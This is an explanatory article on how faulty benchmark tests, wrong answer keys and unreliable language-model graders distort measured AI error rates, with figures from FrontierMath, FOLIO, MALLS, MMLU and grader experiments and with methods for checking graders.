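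Three of the four main defects penalise correct work: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out a requirement, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little, lets incomplete solutions pass. This fourth defect was the one the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Subtracting these leaves roughly a quarter of all tasks with a defect that mainly penalises correct work.

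Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken quarter, perhaps by guessing what the tests required. Correcting a model's score by adding back the share of broken tasks would therefore be wrong.

OpenAI stands to benefit from these findings, since faulty tests make its models look worse. But the examples it published are specific enough for other programmers to check.

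### Wrong answers in mathematics and logic

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

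A wrong reference answer raises the measured error rate far more than it lowers it. The model loses the point whenever it is right, and gains one by mistake only if it makes the same error as the key. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, all scores rose after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

Two logic datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, show the effect on individual models. They test whether a model can translate an English sentence into first-order logic, a formal notation with symbols for "every" and "some". A translation counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked all 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 in MALLS's test set. They didn't select items based on model failures, so their results give a fairer estimate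 of how often the reference formulas are wrong.

The reference formula was wrong in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items, even though MALLS's makers had described its test items as human-checked. Some of the wrong formulas had unmatched brackets, but more often they left out information or put "every" and "some" in the wrong order. Two reviewers trained in logic each checked half of the items and then the other's half. For 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, they disagreed about whether the reference formula was correct, and they settled these disagreements by discussion.

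Brunello and colleagues then compared three models' error rates under the old and new keys:

| Model | FOLIO, old key | FOLIO, new key | MALLS, old key | MALLS, new key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.1% | 25.8% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 52.5% | 41.5% | 47.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.6% | 38.5% | 51.0% | 32.0% |

On FOLIO, Gemma scored 3.4 points higher than Qwen3 under the old key and 15.7 points higher under the new one. The formula predicts this, because a model with more correct answers has more that can be falsely rejected. On MALLS the difference grew much less, from 13.9 to 18 points. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer questions, since the researchers corrected both the key and the list of logical symbols they gave the models.

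The new key still penalises some correct answers, because many sentences have more than one reasonable translation. "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one. A key that lists only one formula marks the other reading wrong. The reviewers found this kind of ambiguity in 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items. On the unambiguous sentences, Gemma's error rate was only 17.3% on FOLIO and 6.1% on MALLS.

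### The boiling points

The chemist Sebastian Pios blamed his AI model for errors in a reference database until he checked the original papers. Qazinform reports that modern reference works had copied some of the false values from century-old studies with inaccurate measurements. The model also exposed a typo in an older paper. If Pios had graded the model against the database without checking the papers, he would have counted each of these cases as a model error.

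When a model disagrees with a reference database, it is reasonable to assume the model is wrong if it makes far more errors than the database. Suppose the database is wrong on 1% of 10,000 molecules, the model is wrong on 5%, and their errors are independent. Then only the model will be wrong on about 500 × 0.99 = 495 molecules, and only the database on about 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the model is at fault in about five of every six disagreements. But if the model is also wrong only 1% of the time, each is equally likely to be at fault. As models improve, it makes less sense to settle disagreements by trusting the reference.

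Checking a second handbook wouldn't have helped much if both had copied the same old measurement. Checking the original paper can only reveal a copying error. If the measurement itself was wrong, someone has to find a better one or measure the boiling point again.

### Language models as graders

Language models that grade other models also reject correct answers, and their false rejection rates vary widely. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same answers without seeing the answer key. When a reviewer rejected an answer, Gemini received the criticism and could revise once.

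| Reviewer | False rejection rate | Detection rate | Share of answers rejected (48% were wrong) | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 35% | 85% | 59% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 56% | 28% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 4% | 2% | 52% |

None of the reviewers would have measured the error rate correctly. Gemini caught the most errors but also rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers. Llama made no false rejections only because it accepted almost everything. If these rates held for a system with a true error rate of 5%, Gemini would report an error rate of about 37% and gpt-oss-20b about 5%. gpt-oss-20b's figure would be almost exactly right only because it would reject about as many correct answers as it missed errors.

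Gemini rejected 18 correct answers in this test, but this did little harm because it changed only 3 of them, all to wrong answers. A system that changed more of the answers it rejected would have lost more correct ones.

The experiment was small, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have made some sound solutions look incomplete. 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances, so its false rejection and detection rates may both be higher than measured.

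A larger test found rates much closer to those of the teaching experts. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 draft answers to 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It got 786 right. Two other models, which had each got 803 right when they answered the questions alone, then read the drafts and gave a final answer:

| Reviewer | Correct answers it changed | Wrong answers it fixed | Final number correct |
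|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 (16%) | 98 (46%) | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66 (8%) | 93 (43%) | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 did more harm than good as a reviewer, although it answered as many questions correctly as GPT-5.4-mini and fixed slightly more errors. A company that chose its reviewer by test scores alone couldn't have told them apart. At these rates, GPT-5.4-mini would also spoil more answers than it fixed if the drafts had an error rate below about 16%.

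These counts depend on MMLU's answer key. If the key is wrong and the draft agrees with it, a reviewer that corrects the draft will be counted as having changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### Checking the grader

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's false rejection rate is to mix outputs known to be correct into her ordinary work and count how many she rejects. METR did this by mixing human-written code that the projects had already adopted into the maintainers' reviews. A reviewer's detection rate can be measured by planting known errors and counting how many she catches.

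The test items should be as hard as the reviewer's usual work, and she must not be able to recognise them. The mix of items also matters a great deal, since the BlackBerry table tripled the false rejection rate of Beck and colleagues' workers. The tester also has to be sure of the answers. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of their AI judge's scores but had to discard eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge that wasn't in the video.

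The same method works for a chatbot. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT a set of verified results from a chemistry experiment and five versions, each with one error she had introduced. In each conversation, she asked for an ordinary evaluation, then wrote that her teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what, and finally asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT found three of the five errors at the first step and the other two at the second. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct results, but still calculated the yield correctly.

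Without the correct version, a tester would have seen only that the teaching assistant's doubts helped ChatGPT find more errors. But one correct case isn't enough to measure a false rejection rate, which Lavinda says would take several. She also scored the conversations herself, knowing which version was which.

A company can also use an *adjudicator*, a more expert reviewer who settles disputed verdicts. Suppose the graders with f = 10% and d = 44% check 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. They reject 117, and the adjudicator finds that only 22 of these are wrong. If the company stops there, it will report an error rate of 2.2%, because the graders missed 28 errors among the 883 outputs they accepted. It should also give the adjudicator a random sample of accepted outputs. If she finds 6 errors in 200, the 883 probably contain about 26, so the estimated error rate is (22 + 26) / 1,000, or 4.8%.

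This takes 317 expert checks and gives a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction needed about 3,500 known-correct outputs for similar precision. The estimate's accuracy still depends on the adjudicator's judgement. She should see the rejected and accepted outputs mixed, without the first verdict or the author's name, since either could influence her.

An adjudicator who sees the AI's arguments may also be swayed by them. The researcher who set Dong and colleagues' reference scores had read the AI judge's comments. The AI judge's scores were on average 0.55 points from those reference scores, but 0.85 points from a consensus of experts who hadn't seen the AI's work. The comments may have swayed the researcher, or they may have revealed real faults that the experts had missed, as with the video on cell division.

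When strong models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, somebody should check the key. The earlier comparison of 37 models showed that this finds faults with little effort. A model can also check the key directly. In Brunello and colleagues' study, Gemma wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. With a model's help, people could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy by reviewing fewer than 20% of the items, whereas without it they would have to review more than 76%. Much of the gain must have come from formulas the model rewrote itself, because correcting 20% of the items by hand could have raised accuracy from 57.5% to at most 77.5%.

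Agreement between models is a reason to check the answer key but not enough to change it, because the models may share an error. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing 48 reports on forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. One kept a model's original answer and the other used a reviewer's. The two methods gave different answers on only five reports, and rechecking those five showed a tie. When the researchers recalculated all 48, each method was right on only eight. At least 35 of the 43 answers on which the methods agreed were therefore wrong, and checking only the disagreements would have missed those errors.
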